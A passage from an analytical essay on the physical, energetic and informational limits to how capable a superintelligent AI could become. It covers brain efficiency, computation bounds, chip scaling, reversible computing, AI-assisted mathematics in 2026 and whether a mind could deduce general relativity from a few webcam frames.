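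His conclusion is also limited to a comparison with artificial brains. He writes that a superintelligence on conventional hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. He thinks brains already get their answers in very few steps, and there is some evidence for this. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and a neuron fires at most 1,000 times a second, so it can fire no more than about 100 times per picture. But an artificial brain running at a computer's clock rate could itself be thousands of times faster than a person, so his conclusion still allows a superintelligence to think far faster than people do.

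### Why evolution did not build a much larger brain

If the brain is millions of times above the thermodynamic limit, evolution left a lot of room for improvement. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 *Scientific American* article by Douglas Fox, explains why the two obvious changes, a bigger brain and smaller parts, don't work well with neurons.

Bigger brains have longer connections, so signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Doubling an axon's width makes its signals only about 40 percent faster but doubles its energy use. Thicker axons also take up more space, which pushes the neurons further apart. In species with bigger brains, the wiring takes up a larger share of the volume, and each region connects directly to a smaller share of the others. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* similarly concludes from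 a mathematical model that brains probably have to give up some computing power to save energy and space.

Primates partly avoid this problem because their neurons are barely larger in species with bigger brains. A human brain fits about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms if it followed the usual rodent pattern.

Random thermal motion limits how small the brain's parts can be. A neuron produces its pulses with ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane that this motion can open by accident. Stiffer valves would open by accident less often but take more energy to open. Neurons instead use many loose valves and respond to their combined effect, so a few accidental openings usually don't matter. A thinner axon has fewer valves, so each accidental opening has a larger effect. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and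 his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain are already near that size and probably fire by accident about six times a second. Slightly thinner ones would fire by accident more than 100 times a second.

Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects animals to gain less and less from devoting more resources to their brains. The article also reports that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. This similarity could mean that evolution has found a design with little room left for improvement, but it is poor evidence about circuits made of anything other than neurons, because all these animals use neurons. Fox writes that evolution has to work with parts that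 have existed for half a billion years, whereas engineers can start again with a new technology. A comment on the article, *[LINK] “The Limits of Intelligence”*, also says that his limits apply to brains that evolve and not to machines made of other materials. Metal wires don't need ion channels, and they carry signals about a million times as fast as the fastest axons.

### Efficiency and headroom

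Even if Cannell were right about every step, machines could still use far more power than a brain, and critics in the comments suggested making more chips. Cannell replied that factories take time to build, and that in 2023 even Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, produced fewer than a million of its most powerful ones a year. Limited chip production could delay AI in pulling ahead of people, but it doesn't limit how far AI could eventually get.

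Cannell's argument is strongest against the scenario he wrote it to oppose, in which an AI becomes vastly more capable within hours or days on the chips it already has. Such an AI couldn't make its hardware more efficient by rewriting its code. But it could still improve its software, and thermodynamics barely constrains how good software can get. Cannell believes the brain's software is close to efficient too, but he calls that argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about energy.

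Intelligence also depends on the method of computation, so a gap of six orders of magnitude doesn't mean that a mind could be a million times as intelligent on 20 watts. Someone who multiplies two long numbers in their head may need several minutes and an enormous number of spikes for a result that a computer gets with a single FLOP. Even if every spike were perfectly efficient, the method would still be very wasteful. More computing power doesn't supply a better method either. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, some 400 times what Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain, but nobody knew how to program it to do what a brain does.

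## What physics and the power supply allow a machine to compute

Physics limits how much any possible computer can do with the energy, space and cooling available to it. The most fundamental limits are so far beyond today's machines that engineers will meet practical obstacles long before reaching them. The strongest doubts about how much computing power AI can get therefore concern electricity and memory chips.

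### The most steps a joule allows

A computer has completed a step when a measurement could distinguish its new state from its old one with certainty. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a minimum time t, which depends only on energy:

t ≥ h / 4E

Here h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

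The proof is short. In quantum mechanics, any state is a combination of parts with definite energies. Write p_n for the weight of the part with energy E_n. Each part goes through a cycle at a rate proportional to its energy, and the overlap between the old state and the new one depends on two sums:

Σ p_n cos(2πE_n t/h) and Σ p_n sin(2πE_n t/h)

A measurement can distinguish the two states with certainty only if both sums are zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Replacing x with 2πE_n t/h and adding up all the parts gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, because the cosines and sines each sum to zero. Rearranging this gives the bound.

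A system that flips back and forth between two states can reach this speed. A long computation has to keep moving to new states, which halves its top speed to about 3 × 10^33 steps a second per joule. The joules counted here are energy the computer contains, not energy it uses up. Splitting the work between processors doesn't raise the total, because a thousand processors with a thousandth of the energy each would all run a thousand times more slowly.

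### The most information a region can hold

Memory has a limit too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived it in 1981 from an argument about black holes. If a box could hold too much information for its size and energy, dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gives the bound in bits:

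I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2), or about 2.6 × 10^43 × M × R

E is the total energy in the region, including the energy of its mass, R is the region's radius in metres, and M is its mass in kilograms. c is the speed of light, and ħ is h divided by 2π. A 1.4-kilogram human brain would fit into a sphere of radius 7 centimetres, so it could hold at most 2.5 × 10^42 bits. Cannell estimated only 10^15 bits for the connection strengths of a brain-sized network.

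Whether intelligence can improve indefinitely depends more on this number being finite than on its being large. A mind with a fixed size and a fixed amount of energy has a finite number of possible states, so it can be organised in only a finite number of ways, and at least one of these must be as good as or better than every other. Such a mind can't keep improving for ever without gaining size or energy, though we can't tell from the bound how good the best version would be.

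Real memories will probably stay far below the bound. Sandberg cites an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that a molecular memory would need about ten atoms per bit and could store 5 × 10^21 bits in a cubic centimetre. At that density, one litre could hold the connection strengths of five billion brains.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of anything contains 9 × 10^16 joules. Multiplying this by 4/h, the rate per joule for flipping between two states, gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Using the rate for long computations would halve this figure.

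No usable computer could come close to this, because all of its mass would have to become energy available for computing. In ordinary matter, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the particles and isn't available for computing. Lloyd describes the fully converted computer as a plasma at about a billion degrees, much like a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to contain or program such a plasma.

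The machine would also have to correct its errors, which means getting rid of unwanted information as heat. Lloyd calculates that it could radiate this heat fast enough only if fewer than one in ten billion operations went wrong. Even then, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, roughly the Sun's entire output.

He also considers a computer made of ordinary matter, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 operations per second in total. This design is more plausible, but heat would still limit it. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off at least 2.9 × 10^19 watts, about 170 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could approach 10^40 operations per second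 only if almost none of them erased a bit.

Getting data in and out would also be difficult. At a trillion bits a second, reading a memory of 10^23 bits one bit at a time would take more than 3,000 years.

### Why a larger mind thinks together more slowly

A bigger computer has more energy, memory and surface for cooling, but signals take longer to travel between its parts. No signal can travel faster than light, which takes about 43 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to Earth's diameter.

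Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time of one processing step. In the human brain, each takes about a millisecond. The mind as a whole takes longer, typically a few hundred milliseconds. Sandberg concludes that an artificial mind running at human speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across before signal delays slowed it down.

A mind's maximum size is inversely proportional to its speed. At 10,000 times human speed, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, the maximum would be 3 kilometres, and at a million times it would be 30 metres. An Earth-sized mind could think as a unit only about twice as fast as a person. These sizes assume that a signal crosses the mind about once for each tenth of a second of human thought. If each thought needed ten round trips, the mind would have to be about 20 times smaller.

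Even so, a large data centre could fit within the 3 kilometres, so the speed of light is not a strong objection to machines that think thousands of times faster than people. It is a better objection to an extremely fast mind the size of a planet.

Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a partial way around the delay. A large system can consist of small, fast groups that exchange results less often. The brain works somewhat like this, since low-level circuits handle most perception and movement before slower, higher-level processes are involved. A planet-sized system could do an enormous amount of thinking in parallel, but it would be more like a civilisation than a single mind. Signal delays would still slow its work on any problem that needs many ideas from different parts of the system, each building on the last.

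### How much better chips and more energy could add

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from existing technology instead. Leaving software aside, it examines how many more calculations chips could perform per joule and how much more energy they could get.

The best AI chips manage about 10^13 FLOPs per joule, about a fifth of the brain's efficiency if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts. Epoch AI estimates that chips of the current kind could still become about 200 times more efficient. Forethought calculates the limit for any chip that erases information by assuming that multiplying or adding two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits, which allows about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs.

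Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar panels on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by another 3,000. Collecting all the Sun's light would multiply it by a further billion.

| Source of improvement | Calculation | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips of the current kind | Epoch AI's estimate | 200 | 2.3 |
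| Chips at the Landauer limit, including the 200 | 3 × 10^19 ÷ 10^13 | 3 million | 6.5 |
| Energy captured on Earth | 100 × 3,000 | 300,000 | 5.5 |
| Energy from the whole Sun | a billion times more | 10^9 | 9 |

Forethought rounds these down to 2, 6, 5 and 9. Hardware could then improve by about 11 orders of magnitude on Earth and 20 with the whole Sun.

The figure of 6.5 orders of magnitude for chips depends heavily on the ten erasures. The efficient multiplier design that Carlsmith cites erases 512 bits, which reduces the figure to 4.8. If each erasure also takes 50 times the Landauer minimum, as Cannell expects of reliable conventional circuits, the figure falls to about 3, not much more than Epoch AI's estimate for current technology. The fourth to sixth orders of magnitude would therefore require a different kind of computer, not just better manufacturing.

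The estimate for energy on Earth is physically possible but extreme. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts (trillions of watts), and 3,000 times as much would be about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Solar panels would have to cover much of the land and sea to supply that much. The hundredfold rise in AI's share is far easier to imagine.

Using the whole Sun would also bring back the problem of delay. Collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would be spread over a sphere that light takes about 17 minutes to cross. The last nine orders of magnitude would therefore provide either a vast number of separate minds or a single very slow mind.

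### What reversible computing would change

Computers that don't erase information could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that they can carry out any computation.

One way to do this is with a Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. An ordinary AND gate discards its inputs, but a Toffoli gate keeps them, so applying it again restores the original state.

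The leftover bits would soon fill the memory, so a reversible computer copies the final answer and then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns those bits to their starting values without erasing them. This takes somewhat more time and memory.

Sandberg points out that a reversible computer would still need energy to correct errors and to learn about the outside world, because both eventually require erasing information. Error correction erases information by turning many possible wrong states into one right state. Learning fills memory with bits that the computer can't predict, and so can't clear by running backwards. Once its memory is full, it has to erase something to make room. A perfectly reliable reversible computer could therefore reason indefinitely about information it already holds on almost no energy, but it would still need energy to keep learning.

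Reversible computers save more energy when they run more slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the example of a sphere of computing material that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. At full speed, its radius could reach 470 metres before it overheated. At 3 percent of that speed, each cubic metre would produce a thousandth of the heat, so the radius could reach 470 kilometres. The larger sphere would do about 30 million times as much computing, but it would need a billion times as much material, and no single chain of thought would run any faster.

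Reversible chips now exist, but their savings are modest. In May 2025 the British startup Vaire said early tests suggested its components could halve the electricity used for many computations, as Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, recovers part of the electrical energy that other chips turn into heat. That August it used around 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

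Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the team deliberately kept the first chip's logic simple because they were concentrating on the resonator, the circuit that recycles the energy. The second design is meant to compete with ordinary chips on performance, power and area. Vaire predicted on its website in 2026 that all computation would be reversible within 15 years.

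A 30 percent saving lets a chip do about 1.4 times as much work per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips use about three million times as much energy as the Landauer limit, so this result is useful engineering but isn't yet evidence that anyone can build a machine that goes beyond the limit.

### Whether a superintelligence would need too much power

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that current chips could never supply a superintelligence, because it would use far more power than any country can produce. They compare the work of thinking to the work of pulling a cart, which takes the same energy whether an ox or a car does it. Their calculation runs as follows:

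1. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated 10 million neurons of a mouse's cortex in great detail, using 270 kilowatts.
2. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts. A real one uses about 12 watts, by their estimate.
3. The simulation needed more than eight hours for one second of brain activity. Keeping up with a real brain would take another 30,000 times as much power. They conclude that the brain is 2.7 × 10^13 times more efficient than computers.
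4. A superintelligence would have to outperform all 8 billion people together, since human achievements are collective.
5. It would have to do so by a factor of at least three, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

The power needed is then

12 watts × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

The United States could generate about 1.2 × 10^12 watts in 2022. Even a machine that only had to outperform one person would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times as much.

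Stiefel and Coggan make a mistake in the third step. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, but they use 900 million, so their results are four times too high. With the correction, the superintelligence would still need about 200 times America's capacity to outperform one person.

The main weakness is the assumption that a machine has to do as much computing as a detailed simulation of brain tissue. Stiefel and Coggan's simulation of a human brain would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s to run in real time, more than 400 million times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to do what the brain does. The number of steps in a computation depends on the method. Adding two numbers by simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would take a supercomputer, though the addition itself needs very little computing. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a less detailed imitation might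 be 1,000 times more efficient, but they rule out clever programs that avoid most of the work. Neither they nor the comparison with the cart proves that such programs are impossible.

With Carlsmith's figure and Forethought's 10^13 FLOPs per joule, one brain's worth of computing takes 100 watts. Running three times that much computing for each of the world's 8 billion people would take 2.4 × 10^12 watts, twice America's generating capacity. So Stiefel and Coggan have a point about the largest version of their scenario, since replacing all human thought on current chips would strain the world's power supply. But a machine could far exceed the best humans at nearly every task without matching the combined computing of all human brains, which includes what they do during sleep and everyday tasks such as driving and cooking.

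Companies are already building data centres with enough power for a very large number of artificial minds. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected companies to add 50 gigawatts in 2027 alone. If all 50 gigawatts went to AI chips running at a fifth of their top speed, the chips would supply about 100 million brains' worth of computing, on the same assumptions. SemiAnalysis is less sure about 2028, when it thinks a long freeze on permits in Texas could be the biggest risk to American construction.

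### Whether chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let AI models run on less memory, bases his objection on the chips. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he complains that people discuss superintelligence as if computation were an abstract idea. Like Cannell, he stresses the resources needed to move data between memory and processor. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data. Larger memories are slower because their contents are further away. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily fit 10^19 FLOP/s on one chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to make it useful.

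Dettmers thinks graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from changes that nobody can repeat for long, such as faster memory, special circuits for the arithmetic that AI uses most, and the move from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. The last example is convincing because a number needs at least one bit, so going below four bits can save at most another factor of four. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

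He bases his forecast on the belief that each equal step in AI performance takes exponentially more computing power. Better chips used to offset this, so the cost of progress rose only gradually. Once chips stop improving, the cost rises exponentially too, and he thought this left one or perhaps two more years of scaling. He thinks a superintelligence couldn't change this, because both the chips and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are already close to the physical optimum.

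Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level software at the computing company Together AI, replied a week later. According to the company's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that large training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical computing power, and that running finished models often uses less than 10 percent. He also argued that the models people were using had been trained on older hardware, so the effects of the newest chips had yet to appear.

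On Fu's figures, raising utilisation from 20 to 100 percent would be a fivefold gain, and software could go beyond that on the same chips only by reducing the number of calculations. Low utilisation also partly supports Dettmers, because one reason chips stand idle is that they are waiting for data. When the two men debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the movement of memory, while Fu stressed the performance that developers were leaving unused.

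Data from 2026 fits Fu's view better. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, published in November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that chips no longer improve in any way that matters, especially because running agents depends heavily on moving data.

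Epoch AI's other estimates are less decisive. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October, it found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Companies could achieve that growth by spending much more money, as Dettmers would expect. In September it reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Much of that fall may come from better software, which Dettmers named as a possible way to make progress without more hardware. But the fall still weakens his larger conclusion, because it means an AI system can become far more capable on a fixed budget even if its chips stay the same.

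His two-year limit has not yet passed, so scaling could still slow down in 2027. If it does, cost is a more likely reason than physics. If each step in performance needed ten times the computing power, Epoch AI's factor of 200 would allow only a little over two steps, while Forethought's 11 orders of magnitude on Earth would allow 11. Whether 11 steps is a lot depends on how much a mind gains from each one.

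## What reasoning can discover without new observations

More computing power lets a mind think for longer, but it gives the mind no new observations. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, makes this limit exact. Reasoning can still discover a lot, because no finite mind has worked out everything that follows from the facts and rules it already has.

### The data processing inequality

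Let W be some fact about the world, X everything a mind has observed, and Y the result of any computation on X. Write I(X; W) for the information that X carries about W, meaning the average number of bits about W that someone gains by learning X. The inequality is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

A conclusion cannot contain more information about the world than the observations it was derived from, because anyone who has those observations can compute the conclusion from them.

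If two theories predict the same data, that data can't help a program choose between them, however clever the program is. Suppose a video shows an apple accelerating towards the floor. In one theory, the room is on Earth and the planet pulls the apple down. In the other, the room is inside a rocket in empty space, and the floor accelerates up towards the apple. If the rocket has the right acceleration, both theories predict the same video. Any program that analyses the video gets the same input either way, so it must give the same output.

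Most observations are only partly ambiguous. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases, and a blood test picks the right one 90 percent of the time. The result provides about 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the disease. With no other evidence, neither a doctor nor a superintelligence can be right more than 90 percent of the time. But X covers everything the mind has observed, including every book it has read, so a well-read mind may find a clue that the doctor missed.

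### What a finite mind has not yet worked out

The inequality does not account for how hard a computation is. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, and anyone who knows the number has all the information needed to find them, but getting 89 and 97 still takes some work. For a number with a thousand digits, the usual methods would take an ordinary computer far longer than the age of the universe. The total information is the same as if someone had written the factors down, but the usable information is much less.

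Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure what an observer with limited computing time can learn. The observer looks for the program P that gives the shortest complete description of some data X, among all programs that finish within the time limit. The length of the description is

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure the observer can learn. For that program, the second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

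How much information a string holds for an observer depends on the observer's computing power. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of random-looking bits. Suppose it turns 256 bits into a million. The string holds only 256 bits of information for a mind with unlimited computing power, which could try every seed, but a mind with realistic computing power would see nearly a million bits of noise and almost no structure.

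Finzi and colleagues also tested rules that produce structure, using a row of 64 cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran the rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, but made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and learned a lot of structure.

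All three rules are equally short, so a mind with unlimited computing power could learn nothing from the results that it couldn't work out from the rule. When models had enough computing power to work through rule 54 step by step, the program they learned suddenly became much simpler. They had probably stopped relying on a large collection of patterns and started running the rule itself. Some of what people call understanding may similarly be a set of shortcuts for minds that can't calculate everything.

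Finzi and colleagues write that computation can create information. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the new information is about what the rules imply, not which rules the world follows. They also warn that a model can learn much structure that is useless for a particular task.

### Skill from the rules of a game

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known case of a machine gaining skill from rules alone. It learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero had done for Go, and became better than any human at all three.

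AlphaZero's training counts as reasoning alone, because every game it played against itself, including the result, was computed from the rules. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning method are both short, whereas the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. By the classical measures, almost none of that information was new. Chollet would count the practice games as experience and so give AlphaZero little credit for intelligence. But a mind that can generate its own experience can learn from it without new observations of the world.

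Self-play works in chess because the rules are complete and always determine who won. A program could also play millions of rounds of a simulated negotiation against itself, but if the simulated opponents behaved differently from real people, it would become very good at negotiating with the simulated opponents rather than with people.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics also has complete rules, and in 2026 AI systems found many results within them that people had not. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that hundreds of long-standing problems were solved with AI between September and late November.

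One of the October results shows in detail where such discoveries can come from. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. For decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent for either problem, and computer scientists hypothesized that none existed. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with methods whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

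Claude's algorithm speeds up the task of computing selected entries in the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Fast methods for multiplying matrices compute every entry, even if only a few are needed. The algorithm takes a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other identities, without success. Other researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and the shortest-route problem into this kind of task, mostly to argue that the task must be hard. Once it turned out to be easier than expected, those conversions gave faster methods for dozens of problems.

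So the main ingredients had been in print for years, some for more than four decades. The practical gain is tiny so far. For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves about 1 percent of the steps, and the new method's enormous overheads would wipe out that saving.

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture has a similar history. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that OpenAI's model found a better one using tools that had been standard for decades in algebraic number theory, a distant field. The mathematician Thomas Bloom explains that people had missed it because someone would have had to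 spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove Erdős's conjecture, think of translating his construction into number theory, and know a rather specialised part of that theory.

In the same month as the 3SUM result, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. Christopher Sogge had posed it in 1991. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the models proved it in every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin pencil needs to point in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case the year before, a result that one mathematician called "once-in-a-century" in Quanta Magazine's *'Once in a Century' Proof Settles Math's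 Kakeya Conjecture* (2025).

The most famous result came on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 to describe how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Alpöge had guided the work towards a promising analogy, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community verified it within a day.

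Claude had failed at the same problem earlier, although Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a partial result. Nobody had observed anything new about prime numbers in the meantime. It's less clear how much the successful proof depends on new ideas. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, uses many things that people had already toyed with. The full proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

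These proofs required no experiments, because the axioms of mathematics are enough to decide whether any given step is valid. A computer can therefore reject a wrong proof without consulting anyone. This lets an AI system try an enormous number of ideas and keep only those that work, even if most fail. For example, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, found for roughly $2,000 of computation, but its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

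People cannot always use a correct proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports complaints that AI companies have flooded the field with papers that are almost impossible for people to understand. Mathematicians may know a theorem is true long before they understand the ideas that would help them prove further theorems.

People disagree about whether this success will carry over to other subjects. Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in a post quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers the possibility that such intelligence doesn't generalise far beyond abstract subjects, so that an AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but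 struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, because planning a wedding depends on facts that can't be worked out by thinking about weddings in general, such as which guests dislike each other.

### General relativity from a falling apple

Physics lies between these cases, since its laws are mathematical but only observation can show which ones hold. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky made the boldest claim about how few observations might be enough to work out those laws. In it, the average human has an IQ of 140, and stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After six weeks, humanity has about four million bits, which turn out to be a single picture from another universe with different physics. The next picture arrives ten years later. Over the decades, people work out much of that universe's physics from a few pictures.

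Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein, whose theory of general relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but one under direct consideration. It might even guess the theory from a single frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

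Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit, but thinks it is very far above what humans achieve. On average, one more bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit unrelated to a quantity provides no information about it.

In 2023, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal disputed the apple claim, but agreed that a few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patterns near its centre shift more than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this, a good enough mind could infer a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame would let it notice that the apple's speed is changing.

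The frames determine little about gravity. A camera taking 30 frames a second would record an apple falling about 5 millimetres between the first and second frames after its release, and about 16 millimetres between the second and third. If the mind knew the scale and the frame rate, it could calculate an acceleration from these distances. It would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly.

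More frames would confirm constant acceleration but would not reveal its cause. The mind might be in a rocket, or the ground might pull on every object with a force that has nothing to do with mass. Under Newton's law of gravity, the pull also weakens with the square of the distance from Earth's centre. During those three frames, the apple gets about two centimetres closer to that centre, which is more than 6,000 kilometres away. The pull changes by about seven parts in a billion, which changes the apple's position by less than the width of an atom.

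Filming two apples wouldn't help either. Newton's theory predicts that they attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would accelerate at only about 3 × 10^-11 metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is about ten times too low, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a sealed enclosure.

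The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even harder to get, and a webcam pointed at an apple would not record it. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers confirmed during a solar eclipse that light passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

A few images can contain plenty of data but little information about the laws of physics. Three ordinary webcam frames contain about 22 million bits, while a reader of titotal's post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* cites an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down. But nearly all the bits in the frames describe things such as the apple's colour and the grain of the background. As an example, titotal describes a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on,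 which produces a huge file that contains almost no information about the room.

Some readers defend a weaker version of the claim. Both Newton's theory and Einstein's predict an almost exact inverse-square force near Earth, so the apple is equally good evidence for either. The choice depends on which theory is simpler, and a mind that found curved geometry as natural as flat geometry might prefer Einstein's. titotal replies that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write. Another reader observes that a complete explanation of a video also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes many more bits than the laws. A small difference in the simplicity of the laws might therefore have little effect on the choice between them.

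titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were in fact computer-generated, and no law of gravity had gone into making them. Readers answered that an artist had still copied real apples, and that a universe able to produce cameras and thinking machines can't have just any physics. These are fair points, but they show only that a mind has some evidence about its world, not that three frames are enough to identify general relativity.

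Much of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. If he meant only that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, he may well be right. Riemann worked out the geometry it uses in the 1850s without drawing on astronomy. The fact that gravity and an accelerating rocket would look the same in the frames could even be a clue, since Einstein started from that equivalence. But titotal takes the claim to be that the mind would give the theory a substantial probability, and on that reading titotal is right. The frames don't contain the information needed to distinguish general relativity from its rivals, and by the data processing inequality, no method of analysing the frames alone can add it.

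Yudkowsky's story supports the same conclusion. After ten years of work on the first picture, two theories remain. The first 128 bits of the second picture refute one of them, and the third picture forces a major revision of the other. His characters need much less data than real physicists do, but they can't find the right theory without new observations. Kelly's physicists, who need a collider, face the same problem at a much more advanced stage.

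### Problems that take exponentially long

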